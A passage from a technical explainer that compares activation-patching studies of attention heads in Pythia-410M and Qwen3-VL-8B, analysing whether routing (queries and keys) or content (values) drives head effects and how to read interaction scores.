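In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found that content had a larger effect than routing in most of the heads they patched. They gave Pythia-410M two prompts, each with 200 symbols that were either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. One prompt contained 50 Bs and the other 150. The outcome was the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful". Neither answer was correct, so the experiment measured only how the number of Bs affected the outcome. The count effect is the change in the outcome between the two prompts.

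For each of four orders of the symbols, a search chose up to 12 of the model's 384 heads. It looked for heads whose outputs at the last position carried the count effect, both when it removed them and when it patched them between the two prompts. Li and colleagues scored each patch by

match = 1 − |count effect − change produced by the patch| / |count effect|.

A patch that reproduces the count effect exactly scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0. Overshooting and undershooting lower the score equally, so patches that produce 88 percent and 112 percent of the effect both score 0.88.

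They then patched the attention pattern and the OV contribution of some of the chosen heads separately.

| Order of the symbols | Count effect | Heads patched | Pattern only | OV only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Cs first | 1.965 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.33 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Random | 3.184 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 1.03 |

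In the alternating and random orders, the heads attended broadly over the Bs and Cs. A head like this can measure a proportion without changing its routing. Suppose it spreads its attention evenly over the 200 symbols and copies a value of 1 from each B and 0 from each C. Its output is 0.25 for 50 Bs and 0.75 for 150 Bs, and the difference comes entirely from content. When the Cs came first, the heads also shifted their attention on the C side, and the pattern patch scored higher than the OV patch.

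The heads also have some effect outside these artificial prompts. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using symbolic prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers, then removed them while the model judged which of two states was supported by more reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers. They didn't separate routing from content on that task, so heads that count symbols mainly through content may work differently on sentences.

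### Does a sum above one mean a negative interaction?

All four pairs of scores sum to more than one. This does not by itself show that routing and content overlap, because each sum should be compared with the effect of patching the same heads' whole outputs, and that effect need not be one.

When the Bs come first, we can make this comparison because the search chose only one head. Patching its whole output scored 0.998 from the high-count prompt into the low-count one, and 0.950 in the other direction. Overshooting can't explain why the separate routing and content scores sum to more than this. A patch's true effect, as a share of the count effect, is never smaller than its score, so the two separate effects sum to at least 1.23. The whole-output effect is at most 1.002 in the first direction and 1.05 in the second.

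The sign of the interaction depends on the direction of the split patches, which Li and colleagues don't state. If we treat the high-count prompt as clean, the possibilities are:

- High to low (denoising): the interaction is the whole effect minus the sum of the two pure effects. Without overshooting, this is 0.998 − 1.23, or about −0.23.
- Low to high (noising): the interaction is the sum of the two total effects minus the whole effect. Without overshooting, this is 1.23 − 0.950 = +0.28.
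- Average of both directions: the interaction enters once with each sign. It cancels if it is the same size in both, so the excess would have to come from a change in the interaction when the rest of the network changes.

A sum above one therefore indicates a negative interaction only if the patches run from high to low and the sum exceeds the whole-output effect. In the alternating order, the sum is 1.04, and the whole-output score for patches from high to low is 0.937. That score is compatible with an effect of 1.063, which is larger than the sum, so knowing the patch direction wouldn't be enough to determine the sign of the interaction.

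The order with the Cs first shows that the sum means little by itself. The three heads in the split test appear to be the first three that the search chose, and patching their whole outputs scored only 0.40. If they are the same heads, patching either half alone recovered more than patching the whole outputs. Li and colleagues caution that the two patches don't divide the complete effect into additive parts.

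### Queries, keys and values in a vision-language model

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) patched queries, keys and values in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. They showed it a row of four panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked which letter was inside a particular shape. They copied activations from a source run into a target run that had a different image and question. They chose the pairs so that each kind of information a patch could move would lead to a different answer.

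This example follows their design.

| Panel | Target image | Source image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | star, E | circle, U |
| 2 | heart, F | square, V |
| 3 | circle, G | heart, W |
| 4 | square, H | star, X |

The target question asks about the star, so the model answers "E". The source question asks about the heart, so the model answers "W". At the word for the shape, a group of heads in the middle layers finds the matching panel. Gandikota and colleagues call these binding heads. They patched these heads, or closely overlapping groups, and got the following results on 500 pairs that they hadn't used to choose the heads.

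| Taken from the source | What the model then does | Answer in the example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | looks for a heart in the target image | F | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | looks for a star, using the source's layout | H | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys of 10 heads | looks for a heart, using the source's layout | G | 95.0% |
| Image values of 16 heads | keeps its own answer | E | 95.4% |

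The model answers "G" rather than "W" after the combined patch because it still reads the letter from the target image. The binding heads therefore determine a location that later heads use. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the binding heads' values carry only the panel's location. The panels are in the same places in both images, which partly explains why these values had almost no effect.

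The reported results also bound the interaction between routing and content for the ten heads in the third row. The unpatched target produced "G" in 0 percent of cases, and patching the queries and keys raised this to 95.0 percent. Patching only the values left the answer unchanged in 96.8 percent of cases, so it can have produced "G" in at most 3.2 percent. Patching queries, keys and values together produced it in 82.6 percent. The interaction is therefore between −12.4 and −15.6 percentage points. Patching in the source's values has little effect by itself, but it makes "G" less frequent when the routing is patched too.

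Queries and keys interact much more strongly. The source's queries alone produced "G" in 8.1 percent of cases, and its keys alone did so in at most 16.9 percent. Together they produced it in 95.0 percent, so the interaction is at least 70 percentage points, although the three patches used slightly different heads.

### From routing to content and back

Sixteen relay heads carry the location to the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the letter. For these heads, the result was the reverse. Replacing the values they read changed the answer to "G" in 87.5 percent of cases, while replacing their queries and keys together left the answer unchanged in 98.4 percent.

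At the colon, 32 gaze heads attend to the image. Replacing their queries with the source's made the model read the source's panel and answer "G" in 74.0 percent of cases. Replacing their image values with the source's left their attention on the target's panel but supplied the source's letter for that panel, so the model answered "U" in 93.7 percent of cases. Routing and content both had large effects in these heads, but on different aspects of the answer.

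To test whether the location acts through the gaze heads' routing, Gandikota and colleagues patched the binding heads while holding the gaze heads' queries at their original values. The model kept its original answer in 98.4 percent of cases. The location therefore results from routing at the binding heads, passes through the relay heads as content, and influences routing at the gaze heads. Under the rule for whole paths, the influence of the shape named in the question counts as routing, although it travels partly as content.

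The binding heads also help the model keep its place when several panels match. After the model writes a letter, they match that letter to its panel. Gandikota and colleagues gave these heads keys from an image in which the last written letter was one panel further right. The model then skipped the panel at the new location in 84.2 percent of cases, while the same change to random heads never had this effect.

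When the gaze heads' queries were patched to point at a panel with the wrong shape, the model answered from that panel in only 22.4 percent of cases. When those heads also used the source's keys for that panel, the figure rose to 85.1 percent. Patching queries alone can therefore understate how much routing matters.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | Heads patched | Difference between the runs | Outcome | Kind of effect |
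|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | all heads, at the last token | whether examples can attend to one another | accuracy with the function vector on new prompts | average of pure and total |
| Li and colleagues | one to three selected heads, at the last token | at least 100 of the 200 symbols | recovery of a change in logit difference | depends on the unstated direction |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 8 to 32 selected heads, at the shape word or the colon | the question, the layout and the letters | share of cases with a particular answer | pure |

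The baselines also differ. Gandikota and colleagues use an ordinary run on another image and question. Wang and colleagues use a run with attention blocked, which no prompt produces, so their results describe the benefit of connecting the examples rather than the effect of changing any of them. Li and colleagues insert averages over prompts with the other count. In three of their orders, each count has only one prompt, so the average is an activation that a prompt produces. In the random order, the average covers many arrangements, and patching it in gives a controlled effect.

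A pure effect can also be much larger than the loss from disabling the same heads. Patching the queries and keys of ten binding heads redirected the answer in 95.0 percent of cases, but blocking those heads from the image changed it in only 14.7 percent, because other heads can also find the panel. Fewer other heads can do the relay heads' work, and when their attention to the text was blocked, the model answered correctly in only 7.8 percent of cases.

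Gandikota and colleagues selected the relay heads by patching values and the gaze heads by patching queries, so we would expect those patches to have large effects. The results on separate pairs confirm that the effects are real, but they don't show whether routing or content matters more in a typical head. We also can't compare effect sizes across the studies, because a 0.2 gain in accuracy, a match of 0.88 and a new answer in 87.5 percent of cases have no common scale.

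The findings "routing matters more" in one study and "content matters more" in another are therefore compatible, because each concerns a particular change, set of heads and outcome. Wang and colleagues kept the words of every example the same and changed only what information each example could receive from the others, which left much of the examples' content intact. Li and colleagues changed at least half of the symbols that the heads read, so the content had to change even if the attention stayed the same.

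The same head can give either result. In the prompt about Anna and Boris, the result depends on which word changes. A counting head that attends evenly would show only a content effect when Bs replace Cs. If a different question made the head attend only to the first half of the sequence, the symbols would stay the same, so any change in its output would come from routing.
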